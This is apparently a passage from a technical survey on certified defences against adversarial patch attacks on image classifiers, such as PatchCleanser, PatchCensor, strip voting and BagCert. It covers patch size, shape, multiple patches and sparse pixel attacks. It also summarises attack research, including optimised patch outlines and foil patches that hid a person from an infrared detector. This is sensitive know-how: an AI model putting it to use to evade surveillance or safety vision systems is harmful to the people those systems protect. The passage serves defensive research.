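Classifiers that list several objects in one picture lose certificates faster as the assumed patch grows. *PatchDEMUX* treats each kind of object as a separate yes-or-no question and runs PatchCleanser on each. Its score is average precision, which summarises the share of listed objects that are really there as the classifier lists more of those present. The certified version counts every answer without a proof as wrong. In tests on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, certified average precision fell to 0.27% when the assumed patch covered 32% of the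 image.

Assuming that there is only one patch slightly improves the certified result. Suppose a picture contains a dog, a bicycle and some people, and a patch could hide any of them from the classifier. If the patch positions that could hide the dog and the bicycle are all in one corner and those that could hide the people are near the top, one patch cannot hide all three. The classifier must still recognise at least one, although the defender cannot say in advance which. Counting in this way gives a certified average precision of 51.2% for patches of 0.5%, 38.0% for 2%, 19.7% for 8% and 6.2% for 32%. Clean average precision fell only from 85.7% to 70.0% over the same range. These models were not trained on partly hidden images. In a separate test, such training raised the 2% result to 44.9%.

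PatchDEMUX describes a 32% patch as unlikely because a person would easily spot it. That is reasonable where someone looks at the images, but the original argument for studying visible patches was that many systems run without anyone looking at the images.

### What the object allows

The object itself limits how large a patch any defence can certify against, most simply when the patch can cover the whole object. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet is generally higher for larger objects, and their examples of small objects include some that a 32-pixel square can hide completely.

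Certified accuracy also depends on the class. It was 100% for some classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, and only 4% for others, including screens and the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. The Appenzeller has close lookalikes among ImageNet's other dog classes, which may explain the low figure. Accuracy depends on how much of the picture distinguishes an object from the nearest alternative, and for some objects this is a small area.

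Traffic signs are an extreme case. If a patch can cover every pixel in which a 30 sign differs from an 80 sign, an attacker can turn one into the other, and no defence can certify both. A defence that must always give an answer reaches this limit at a smaller patch size. As with the "cat" and "dog" marks earlier, an attacker could produce the same image from either sign by changing half of those pixels, so such a defence can certify both signs only if two patches together cannot cover all the pixels in which they differ.

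PatchCleanser reaches its limit even earlier, because its masks are larger than the patch. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, the patch corresponds to a sticker about 12 cm wide on a 75 cm sign, and each mask to a square about 22 cm wide. In their smaller network, masks at the edge of the image had an error rate of only about 3%, far lower than the rates for the four central masks. Training with the defence's masks raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the smaller network.

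The patch size did not change between those two sets of results, so most of the failure came from the training. Similarly, in the PatchCleanser paper, a ResNet's certified accuracy on images of house numbers against a 2.4% patch was 0.9% with ordinary training and 65.3% after training with large random squares blanked out. A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the defender has assumed too large a patch, unless the classifier has learned to handle the masks.

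Without that training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy against the attack that Saxena and colleagues tried. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of the attacked signs correctly on its own and 74.6% inside PatchCleanser. After the mask training, it classified 80.7% correctly on its own and 85.7% inside PatchCleanser. The patches were all digital, and they targeted the classifier without its defence, so a patch designed for the whole system might do more damage.

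### Raising an alarm instead

Some defences allow larger patches because their guarantee is weaker. They ensure only that an attack on a certified image will either fail to change the answer or set off an alarm, not that the defence will recover the right label from the attacked image.

McCoyd and colleagues built the first certified defence of this kind. It slides a blank square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each position. The square is two pixels wider than the largest allowed patch, so it measures 7 × 7 for a 5 × 5 patch. At nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3 × 3 block, the square hides the whole patch. On an MNIST image, the 7 × 7 square has 22 × 22 = 484 possible positions. The basic version of the defence looks for 3 × 3 blocks in which all nine predictions agree, and raises an alarm if two such blocks have different labels.

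Suppose the classifier is right in all nine images where the square hides the patch. The predictions for those images form a block that agrees on the correct label. If the attacker makes another block agree on a wrong label, the defence raises an alarm. Otherwise, the correct label is the only one with an agreeing block. Because the defence never has to determine which block is correct, it does not need the second round of masks that PatchCleanser uses to do so.

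Allowing the defence to raise an alarm also relaxes the limit that the object imposes on patch size. Suppose an attacker changes half of the distinguishing pixels on a 30 sign and produces an image that could equally have started as an 80 sign. A defence that has to name the speed will get one of the two cases wrong, but an alarm is acceptable in both. The patch therefore only has to be too small to cover all the pixels that distinguish the two signs.

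*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) used this approach against patches of up to 25% of the image. The defence works with vision transformers, here with tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. It repeats the classification with different square groups of tiles left out and accepts the answer only if every result matches the one for the full image. A 32-pixel patch can touch up to three tiles in each direction, so each group contains 3 × 3 tiles and has 144 possible positions. For a 112-pixel patch, each group contains 8 × 8 tiles and has only 49 possible positions. Defending against larger patches therefore takes less computing time, although each 8 × 8 group hides about a third of the image.

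The proof assumes that a clean image passes the check with the correct label and that an attacked version of it also passes. At least one group of tiles contains the whole patch, and leaving that group out gives the same label for both images. All the results for each image agree, so the attacked image also has the correct label.

The next table compares PatchCensor with PatchCleanser on ImageNet. The PatchCensor figures are for models that Huang and colleagues trained further on images with missing regions. The last two columns show PatchCensor's results on the German traffic signs.

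| Largest patch | PatchCleanser, certified | PatchCensor, certified | PatchCensor, alarms on clean photographs | PatchCensor, certified signs | PatchCensor, alarms on clean signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.1% | 69.4% | 24% | 70.3% | 29% |
| 8% | 46.1% | 60.5% | 35% | 49.3% | 50% |
| 25% | 20.5% | 45.6% | 52% | 28.3% | 71% |

The gap in certified accuracy between the two defences on photographs widens from 7 points to 25 as the patch grows. This shows that guaranteeing an alarm against a large patch is much easier than guaranteeing a correct answer. It does not make PatchCensor the stronger defence, because the two guarantees are different.

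PatchCensor's false alarms are a serious drawback. With the limit at 25%, it would raise one for about half of ordinary photographs and 71% of ordinary signs. Without the extra training, it did much worse on signs. Certified accuracy fell from 40.9% with a 2% limit to 6.7% with a 25% limit, and 93% of clean signs set off the alarm. Huang and colleagues suggest that a driver could take over when a driving assistant raises a warning, but drivers would not tolerate so many warnings.

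The clean accuracy they report, more than 82% for these ImageNet models at every patch size, does not account for alarms. If an alarm counts as a missing answer, the share of clean images that PatchCensor answers correctly equals its certified accuracy, because both count images with the right label and no alarm. On that basis, its clean accuracy with a 25% limit is 45.6%, while PatchCleanser's is still above 80%. Xiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ran the Minority Reports method with PatchCleanser's masks. It certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, but when they tuned it to a clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified only about 60%, much the same as PatchCleanser.

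An attacker may also be content to set off the alarm every time. Xiang and colleagues point out that this could disable a system with no person to fall back on, such as a fully driverless car.

The guarantee applies only to images that pass the check before the attack, so an attacker may still succeed with an image that fails it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a mud turtle. On the clean photograph, 69 of the 122 results were "mud turtle" and 53 were "terrapin", so the defence would have raised an alarm. After the attack, all 122 were "terrapin", so the defence accepted the wrong answer.

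### Estimating the size from the attacked image

Yang and colleagues try to avoid choosing a size in advance. Their method, IBCD (Iterative Black-box Certified Defense), estimates the patch's size from the image it receives and then passes the estimate to an existing defence such as PatchCleanser. The idea is to shrink the masks until they no longer hide the patch:

1. Classify the image without a mask, then with masks at least as large as the largest patch considered possible. If all the labels agree, treat the image as clean and return a patch size of zero.
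2. Otherwise, take each mask that changed the label and add every mask of the same size on top of it in turn. If all the resulting labels agree, conclude that the mask hides the patch, and record the label as the correct one.
3. Repeat the test with smaller masks. When no mask gives consistent labels any more, or the consistent label differs from the recorded one, return the previous mask size as the estimate.

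The method still needs a maximum patch size, which Yang and colleagues set at a quarter of the image, or 112 pixels on ImageNet. They give three reasons: some objects are smaller than that, the search needs a starting point, and existing defences can hardly certify anything larger. All three concern what defences can manage, so they are not evidence that attackers will stay below 112 pixels.

In their tests on ImageNet, the estimates were always too large, which is safe but lowered certified accuracy. A real patch of 30 pixels gave an estimate of 51, and certified accuracy fell from 57.9% with the true size to 53.3%. For 50 pixels the estimate was 85, and certified accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.9%. For 110 pixels it was 141, above the method's maximum, and certified accuracy fell from 22.0% to 9.6%. A defender who always assumed 110 pixels would have had 22.0% throughout, more than twice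 what the estimate gave against the largest patches.

The estimate does better against small patches, but only if the attacker's patch behaves in a way that reveals its size. Yang and colleagues simulated the test patches and assumed that the classifier would be wrong whenever even one pixel of the patch was visible. They call this the strongest possible attack. Such a patch is certainly the most damaging to an undefended classifier, but it is also the easiest to measure, because the labels stop being consistent as soon as the masks are too small.

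An attacker who knows about the search would want the opposite. Suppose the real patch is 64 pixels wide, and the attacker chooses its pixels so that the classifier gives the correct label when a much smaller mask covers only the middle. The search would accept the smaller mask as large enough and continue. If it returned 30 pixels, PatchCleanser would prepare masks 62 pixels wide, which are too small to hide the patch. The same patch would still have to mislead the classifier under those masks. That may be difficult, and tests with simulated patches don't measure how difficult. But a certificate has to rule out this attack, and the paper's theorem does so only by assuming that every visible patch pixel causes an error.

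A patch larger than the maximum can defeat the search at its first step. If no mask hides the patch and the classifier gives the same wrong label every time, the labels agree, so IBCD returns a size of zero, as it does for a clean image.

Even for patches within the maximum size, the search adds no guarantee beyond that of a fixed size. Its first round reliably identifies the correct label only if the classifier is right under every pair of the largest masks. If that condition holds, PatchCleanser with fixed masks of that size would also return the correct label for any patch up to the maximum. The attacker can influence the estimated patch size but not the quarter-image maximum, so a proof can use only the maximum as its bound. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy at that size is 20.5%.

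## Patch shape: rectangles, strips and irregular outlines

Neither PatchCleanser nor strip voting can certify an image against every patch that covers 2% of its pixels, because both guarantees also depend on the patch's shape. PatchCleanser needs the patch to fit inside a mask, and strip voting needs it to touch few strips.

A frame one pixel wide around the edge of a 224 × 224 image has 4 × 224 − 4 = 892 pixels. That is about 1.8% of the image and fewer pixels than a 32-pixel square, but the only rectangular mask that hides the whole frame is as large as the image. In strip voting, every vertical strip runs from the top edge to the bottom and so contains part of the frame, which lets the attacker influence all 224 votes. On a tightly cropped sign 75 cm wide, the frame would be a line about 3 mm thick around the rim. Only an experiment could show whether such a thin line would mislead a good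 classifier, but neither defence's certificate rules it out.

For strip voting, the patch's orientation also matters. With strips 19 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide and 100 tall touches 5 + 19 − 1 = 23 strips, so the correct class needs a lead of 46 votes. Turned on its side, the same patch touches 118 strips, and the required lead is 236, more than the 224 votes available.

| Patch (width × height) | Share of image | Smallest square that contains it | Strips touched | Lead needed |
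|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2.0% | 32 pixels | 50 | 100 |
| 5 × 100 | 1.0% | 100 pixels | 23 | 46 |
| 100 × 5 | 1.0% | 100 pixels | 118 | 236 (impossible) |
| 32 × 224 | 14.3% | 224 pixels | 50 | 100 |
| One-pixel frame | 1.8% | 224 pixels | 224 | 448 (impossible) |

With strip voting, a full-height column 32 pixels wide requires no larger vote lead than a 32-pixel square, although it has seven times the area. A certificate for the square therefore covers the column too.

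### Votes from small squares

In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) point out that an attacker has no reason to prefer squares to other rectangles. Their defence, BagCert, takes its votes from small squares of the image instead of strips, and a single run of the network produces all the votes. In their best version for CIFAR-10, each vote depends on a 7 × 7 pixel square, and the votes form a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 positions. At each position the network gives every class a 1 or a 0, and the class with the highest total wins.

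A patch w pixels wide and h high can affect votes at no more than (w + 6)(h + 6) positions. That is 121 positions for a 5 × 5 square and 210 for a 24 × 1 line in either orientation. The line can therefore affect about 1.7 times as many votes as the square, although it covers almost the same area.

BagCert also uses a sharper test than the vote margin of Levine and Feizi, which assumes the worst case, that every vote within the patch's reach originally favoured the correct class. BagCert checks each patch location separately and counts only the votes outside the patch's reach. Among those, the correct class must lead every rival by more than the number of positions the patch can affect. This test raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points without changing the model.

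The training rewards the model for increasing the correct class's lead, up to a chosen margin, without going through a list of patch shapes. In the best version, the margin is half the number of positions, which by the paper's formula corresponds to a patch that affects 256 positions. The 24 × 1 line affects only 210, so the training prepares the model for it too.

On CIFAR-10, BagCert had a clean accuracy of 86% and certified 60% of images against a 5 × 5 patch. Against rectangles with an area of 24 pixels, it certified at least 40% whatever their proportions. Strip voting fell to almost 0% against flat patches of 24 × 1 and 12 × 2. The 24 × 1 patch touches at least 24 of the 32 strips, so certification would require a lead of at least 48 votes, which is impossible with 32 strips. BagCert is weaker on larger images, certifying 22.9% of ImageNet images against a 32-pixel square, compared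 with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

### Six rectangles that contain all the others

PatchCleanser's theorem allows masks of any shape. A frame-shaped mask would hide the one-pixel frame and almost nothing else, so the frame is easy to defend against if the defender expects it. The difficulty is having a suitable mask for every shape an attacker might choose.

Xiang and colleagues solved this for all upright rectangles that cover at most 1% of the image, or 501 pixels. These thousands of rectangles range from lines of 1 × 224 pixels to squares of 22 × 22, but each fits inside at least one of six larger rectangles.

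| Height of the patch | Greatest possible width | Rectangle that contains it (height × width) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5 × 224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12 × 83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23 × 38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39 × 20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84 × 12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224 × 5 |

For example, a patch between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 501 / 6 pixels wide, rounded down to 83, so it fits inside the 12 × 83 rectangle. The other rows are calculated the same way, and the height ranges leave no gaps. The defender computes a set of masks for each of the six rectangles and uses all of them together.

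This requires much more computation. If each rectangle gets six mask positions along every axis on which it can move, there are 156 masks, and a certificate requires 12,246 predictions instead of 666. The masks also hide more of the image. Those for the 5 × 224 rectangle are 41 pixels high and as wide as the image, so two of them can hide 37% of it, compared with at most 12% for a 1% square.

Xiang and colleagues tested the combined masks on 500 random ImageNet images. Certified accuracy was 49.8% against any 1% rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 82.6% and 92.6%. The 18-point drop on ImageNet is close to the 20-point drop for PatchCleanser when the limit for a square rises from 1% to 8%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the extra masks (85.4%) than without them (84.2%), possibly because a wrong label has to pass more second-round tests.

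### Outlines that fit no rectangle

The six rectangles cover only patches whose sides are parallel to the edges of the image. If a strip 100 pixels wide and 5 high is tilted by one degree, it spans about 7 rows, and none of the six rectangles contains it. The masks are larger than the rectangles and would still hide the strip at most positions, but an attacker could choose a position where they don't. At 45 degrees, the strip spans about 74 pixels in each direction, and none of the 156 masks can hide it at any position.

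A larger set of rectangles would not solve the problem in general. An L-shaped line along two edges of the image has 447 pixels, less than 1% of the total, but the only rectangle that contains it is the whole image. The defender also cannot list every outline and make a mask for each, because just ten pixels joined edge to edge can form 36,446 different shapes, counting rotations and reflections separately.

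Chiang and colleagues tested how well certified robustness to squares carries over to other shapes. Their defence lets every pixel inside the patch take any value from black to white and keeps the rest fixed. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each of the network's outputs. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case at every patch position, the image is certified. The patch's shape only determines which pixels can vary, so Chiang and colleagues could certify models trained on squares against other shapes without retraining.

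On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy when the attacker could change 25 pixels was 30.3% for a square, 30.7% for a parallelogram, 30.1% for a diamond, 29.0% for a line and 25.1% for the worst of several rectangles, some of which had slightly more pixels. On MNIST, it fell from 59.7% for a square to 50.9% for the worst rectangle and 32.4% for a line. Chiang and colleagues call the transfer surprisingly good, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but hard to accept for lines on MNIST. Each figure assumes that the defender knows the patch's shape in advance. If the attacker could choose among all five shapes, certified accuracy on MNIST would be at most 32.4%.

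Chiang and colleagues also tried a limit on area alone. The attacker may change any k pixels, wherever they are, so a certificate covers every outline with that many pixels. The calculation assumes that, for each unit in the network's first layer, the attacker picks the k pixels that influence it most. With k = 10, about 1% of the image, the method certified 86.8% of MNIST images and 25.6% of CIFAR-10 images. They thought it was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, where 1% of an image is about 500 pixels.

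### Attacks that optimise the outline

An attacker could cut a patch into a shape that the certificate does not cover. Several attacks search for the outline that does the most damage.

In 2022, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Shape Matters*, described a patch whose outline is a polygon around a central point. Rays run from the centre to the corners, and the attack changes the shape by lengthening or shortening them. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in a ray affects the classifier, but a pixel is normally either inside the patch or outside it, with nothing in between. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the hard edge with a very steep slope,

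M(C) = ½ [ tanh( −100 (|CO| / |DO| − 1) ) + 1 ],

where O is the centre, C is the pixel, and D is the point where the line from O through C crosses the outline. M is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside. A penalty applies whenever the area exceeds the limit. For the last 30% of the steps, the attack fixes the shape and adjusts only the pattern inside it.

Plain white patches were used to measure the effect of shape alone. The table shows how often the classifier ResNet-152 was wrong. The figures for 5% come from the paper's appendix. The columns for fixed shapes give the best result for any square or circle.

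| Area limit | White, fixed shape | White, optimised shape | Optimised pattern, fixed shape | Optimised pattern and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 44.8% | 52.2% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 74.4% | 78.8% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 18.4% | 91.3% | 93.1% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 23.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 27.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Shape makes a large difference when the attacker cannot control the patch's pattern. When the attacker can control the pattern, shape adds about 7 points for the smallest patches and nothing at 5%, where the attack already succeeds almost every time. The optimised patches were somewhat smaller than the limit allowed.

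Chen and colleagues then filled in the dents of the white patches, turning each into its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. At the 3% limit, the hulls covered more than twice the area of the original patches but succeeded only 5.0% of the time, compared with 23.6% for the originals. The extra area did not help because the hulls were entirely white, so the attack could not leave the dents unpainted.

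One of the paper's example patches covers 2.1% of the image, but its hull covers 6.2%, so any square that contains it must be at least 56 pixels wide. This exceeds the usual limit. A certificate for a 32-pixel square does not apply to the patch, although both are described as covering 2% of the image.

Optimising the shape gained very little against certified defences. With a 2% limit, the error rate rose from 31.3% for the best fixed shape to 32.7% against PatchGuard, and from 13.3% to 13.4% against the smoothing defence of Levine and Feizi. However, the patches stayed at randomly chosen positions. The test also left out at least one shape that strip voting cannot certify against, the frame, because an outline drawn around a single centre cannot form one.

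Optimising the shape gave a larger advantage with printed patches. Chen and colleagues placed printed patches covering 5% of the image beside everyday objects and photographed them with a phone. The classifier misclassified 60% of the photographs with the optimised shape, compared with 34% and 44% for two attacks with fixed shapes and 16% with no patch. There were only 50 photographs, and turning the camera 30 degrees to either side reduced the optimised shape's error rate to between 40% and 44%.

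*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on models that estimate distance from a single picture. The patch covered a ninth of a car. Optimising its shape and position as well as its pattern raised the average error in the car's distance from 16.5 to 19.2 metres. The paper reports the two changes together, so part of this modest gain may come from the position.

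### Shapes for infrared cameras

Shape matters most for thermal cameras, which record heat and hardly register printed colours. An attacker can cut a patch from heat-blocking material so that it appears as a dark area on a warm body, but can then design almost nothing except its outline. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) criticises the polygon used by Chen and colleagues for its harsh, unnatural edges and replaces it with smooth curves through movable points. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) uses similar curves to shape several patches together against face recognition in near-infrared light.

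Smooth outlines of this kind had a drawback. The attacks could not calculate gradients for them and had to search by trial and error. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, solved this by writing the outline as a Fourier series,

F(t) = Σ c_k e^(ikt), with k from −K to K,

which traces a closed curve as t goes from 0 to 2π. The coefficient c₀ sets the position, c₁ and c₋₁ set a basic ellipse, and the others add finer detail. For each pixel, the attack calculates how many times the curve winds around it, which is once for a pixel inside a simple curve and zero for one outside. This number changes smoothly with the coefficients, so gradient descent can adjust the outline directly. The curve can also take forms that rays from a single centre cannot draw.

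Yong and colleagues used these patches to hide people from object detectors. A detector reports a person only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, so a weak attack can look strong if the threshold is high. In their tests on YOLOv3, an earlier attack with smooth curves hid about 95% of people at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6. The Fourier shapes did better at every threshold while covering about 12% of the box around each person. More detailed outlines were more effective, with the average drop in the detector's confidence rising from 0.32 at K = 3 to 0.72 at K = 6, although the patch's area could also vary between these settings.

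They then cut a patch from foil-backed insulation and had a person carry it towards the camera. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed the person in every frame between 45 and 35 metres, in 88% between 35 and 25 metres, and in 31% between 25 and 15 metres. At a threshold of 0.1, the attack succeeded in at most 11% of frames at any distance.

Yong and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on images of people with rectangles, triangles, ellipses and stars on them, but the attack still worked when they optimised new Fourier shapes against the retrained detector. Training on Fourier shapes did make the detector more resistant. The test used only a single pass through the training images, but it suggests that a detector that has learned to cope with a few regular shapes may not cope with an optimised one.

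### Squares against irregular shapes of the same size

In one experiment, square patches appeared to work better than irregular ones. Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024), in *BadPatch*, present a method that turns an ordinary picture into a patch for clothing, with an outline that can follow the object in the picture. To isolate the effect of shape, they compared square and irregular patches of the same size, both filled with random noise. The squares hid people more often from 10 of 11 detectors, by 0.1 to 6.2 percentage points. Averaged over all 11, the success rate was 17.7% for squares and 15.4% for irregular patches. Wang and colleagues conclude that effective irregular patches are harder to design.

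This is compatible with the other results, because nobody had optimised these outlines or the noise inside them. A plain grey patch did about as well as the square of noise on most of the detectors, so the comparison probably measures how well each shape covers a person. An arbitrary irregular outline seems to do this slightly worse than a square, whereas Chen and colleagues and Yong and colleagues found their outlines by searching for weaknesses in a particular model. An irregular outline also doesn't prevent a strong attack. On the detector YOLOv3-tiny, irregular noise succeeded 19.0% of the time, but an irregular patch whose pattern BadPatch had optimised for that detector succeeded 86.1% of the time.

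## Defending against more than one patch

An attacker who can attach one sticker can usually attach two. A certificate for a single patch covers both only if they fit together inside the assumed square, so it doesn't cover stickers on opposite sides of an object. Masking and voting can both allow for several patches, but far fewer images then qualify for a certificate, and masking also needs many more classifier runs.

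### Masks in combination

Xiang and colleagues extend PatchCleanser to K patches by replacing each mask with a combination of K masks. Every patch has at least one mask that hides it, so some combination hides all K patches. The proof is otherwise the same as for one patch, but the classifier must now be right under every pair of combinations, which means up to 2K masks at once, rather than every pair of single masks.

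The table shows how quickly the numbers grow with 36 masks. The last column assumes patches 22 pixels wide, or 1% of the image, for which each mask is 55 pixels wide.

| Patches | Combinations in one round | Pairs of combinations | Different images to check | Most the masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 630 | 666 | 12% |
| 2 | 630 | 198,135 | 66,675 | 24% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 25,486,230 | 2,390,829 | 36% |

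Many pairs of combinations produce the same image. For example, masks A and B followed by C and D hide the same pixels as A and C followed by B and D. The fourth column gives the number of distinct images, including those where both rounds use the same masks.

A certificate against two patches takes 100 times as many predictions as a certificate against one. Saxena and colleagues checked 2,000 traffic signs against a single patch, and the same number of classifier runs would cover only 20 signs against two patches. In practice fewer predictions are needed, because the check can stop at the first wrong one and only certified images need the full number.

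The need for 2K masks comes from the problem itself rather than from the proof. Suppose two pictures from different classes differ only in four small marks. An attacker with two patches can turn either picture into the same image, by changing two of the marks in the first or the other two in the second. A defence that always gives an answer must be wrong in at least one case, so it cannot certify both pictures. The four-mask check rejects at least one of them, because four masks can hide all the marks and leave two identical images.

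### Adding up the votes

Strip voting needs no extra classifier runs for several patches. It still classifies 224 strips, and only the required lead changes. If the patches have widths v₁ to v_K and the strips are b pixels wide, the correct class needs a lead of

2 × [ (v₁ + b − 1) + … + (v_K + b − 1) ]

votes, or slightly more if it would lose a tie. Splitting a patch in two is expensive because each piece adds its own b − 1 strips. With 19-pixel strips, a 32-pixel square requires a lead of 100. Two 22-pixel squares have about the same total area, but each touches 40 strips, so together they require a lead of 160. If only two classes receive votes, the correct one must win by at least 192 to 32.

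No lead can exceed 224, which limits the size of the patches that strip voting can certify against.

| Patches | Widest square that allows a certificate | Total area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 pixels | 17.6% |
| 2 | 38 pixels | 5.8% |
| 3 | 19 pixels | 2.2% |
| 4 | 10 pixels | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4 pixels | 0.2% |
| 6 | none | none |

Six single pixels can therefore rule out a certificate if they are far enough apart horizontally. Vertical distance makes no difference. Any number of stickers stacked within the same 22 columns touch the same 40 strips, so a lead of 80 is enough to protect against all of them.

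### Results against two patches

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser against two square patches, each covering 1% of the image, using 500 random images from each of three datasets, including ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Attacker's limit | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
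| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, doubling the area of a single patch lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. Dividing that doubled area between two patches lowered certified accuracy by another 17 points. Clean accuracy with the two-patch defence was still 83.8%.

The 45.8% for two small squares is almost the same as PatchCleanser's 46.1% against a single square covering 8% of the image. Yet the four default-size masks used for the two small squares hide at most 24% of the image, while the two masks used for the 8% square can hide up to 32%. Four separate masks seem to do more harm for their area than two larger ones, probably because they can hide several distinguishing features at once.

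The most recent figures come from MRCert. To certify an image that already carries a patch, MRCert must allow for a second one, so its strictest check requires a correct prediction under every combination of four masks. Zhou and colleagues note that PatchCURE would need to meet the same condition to certify against two patches, so their results for this check also show how well a masking defence works against two patches.

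| Dataset | One 16-pixel patch (PatchCURE) | Two 16-pixel patches (four-mask check) | One 32-pixel patch (PatchCURE) | Two 32-pixel patches (four-mask check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.5% | 38.7% | 53.4% | 15.6% |
| ImageNette | 97.2% | 87.4% | 93.7% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 63.3% | 80.9% | 28.2% |

In the corresponding test for voting, the leading class must keep its lead even if two patches change votes. VOT reached 30.5% on ImageNet with 16-pixel patches and 12.1% with 32-pixel patches. Neither defence improves on PatchCleanser's 2021 result of 45.8% against 22-pixel patches, although that figure comes from only 500 images. Better training might help, since Zhou and colleagues used PatchCURE's original training method and did not train the classifier to handle the worst masks.

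Zhou and colleagues also found that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. On a tightly cropped sign 75 cm wide, a 48-pixel patch would be a sticker about 16 cm across. Computing time does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Certifying the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

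Certificates that guarantee only an alarm lose much less accuracy, because against K patches they need K masks at a time instead of 2K. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested HiCert, a defence of this kind, on 5,000 ImageNet images with a total patch area of 1% of the image. Certified accuracy was 82.0% for one square, 81.1% for one rectangle of any proportions and 80.2% for two squares.

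These figures make HiCert look better than it is, because it can certify an image that sets off the alarm even without a patch. HiCert raises an alarm if any masked image gets a different label from the full image, or if the classifier has low confidence in its label for a masked image. Among clean photographs that the model classified correctly, the share that set off an alarm rose from 47% when defending against one square to 61% when defending against two.

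### From small patches to scattered pixels

As patches become smaller and more numerous, the attack turns into one that changes a fixed number of pixels anywhere in the image. Researchers call this a sparse attack, or an L0 attack, after the norm that counts changed pixels.

Certificates designed for compact patches can fail against a few scattered pixels. In BagCert, a 5 × 5 patch can affect 121 of the 1,024 voting positions, but the same 25 pixels can affect all of them if the attacker spaces them seven pixels apart in a grid. With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, 18 separate pixels make certification practically impossible, because the classifier would have to recognise the object with all 36 masks in place, and together they hide the whole image.

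A defence against sparse attacks can also use voting, but with scattered pieces of the image instead of compact ones. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k randomly chosen pixels, blank out the rest and classify what remains. They repeat this with many random selections and return the most common label. If the image has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them, the chance that a selection includes at least one changed pixel is

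Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. All other selections look exactly as they did before the attack, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than Δ. The answer is safe if the correct label's share is greater than 0.5 + Δ.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the best version of the defence keeps 45 of them. If the attacker changes 8 pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the classifier must give the correct label for at least 88% of the selections. There are too many selections to try them all, so the defence samples 10,000, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

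The formula depends only on the number of changed pixels, so the certificate covers any number of patches of any shape, in any position, as long as they contain at most ρ pixels in total. This removes the assumptions about shape and number, but the certified sizes are tiny. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against changes to 8 pixels on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. Sixteen pixels are about 0.03% of an ImageNet image, and a 32×32-pixel patch contains 64 times as many.

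This method cannot certify against larger numbers of changed pixels. On ImageNet, its best version keeps 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels. If an attacker changed 2% of the image, fewer than two in a billion selections of 1,000 pixels would avoid every changed pixel. Strip voting can certify against a square of the same area only because the changed pixels lie close together.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) avoids the random sampling by dividing the pixels among many small classifiers, each of which uses only its own share in training and prediction. A changed pixel can then affect only one vote and reduce the lead by at most two, so the certificate covers a number of changed pixels equal to half the lead, rounded down. The guarantee holds with certainty, even if the attacker has also altered the same pixels in the training images.

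This method raised the median certificate to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, compared with 10 on both for the best version of random selection. A 13-pixel certificate covers a 3 × 3 patch but not a 4 × 4 one.

Chiang and colleagues compared their method, based on output ranges, with the random selection of Levine and Feizi. The table shows certified accuracy when the attacker may change up to the given number of pixels anywhere in the image.

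| Changed pixels | MNIST, output ranges | MNIST, random selection | CIFAR-10, output ranges | CIFAR-10, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

On MNIST, the 90.8% for any four pixels is close to the 91.5% that Chiang and colleagues certified against a 2 × 2 patch. So scattering the pixels does not always make certification much harder, at least when the images are simple and the network is trained for the purpose.

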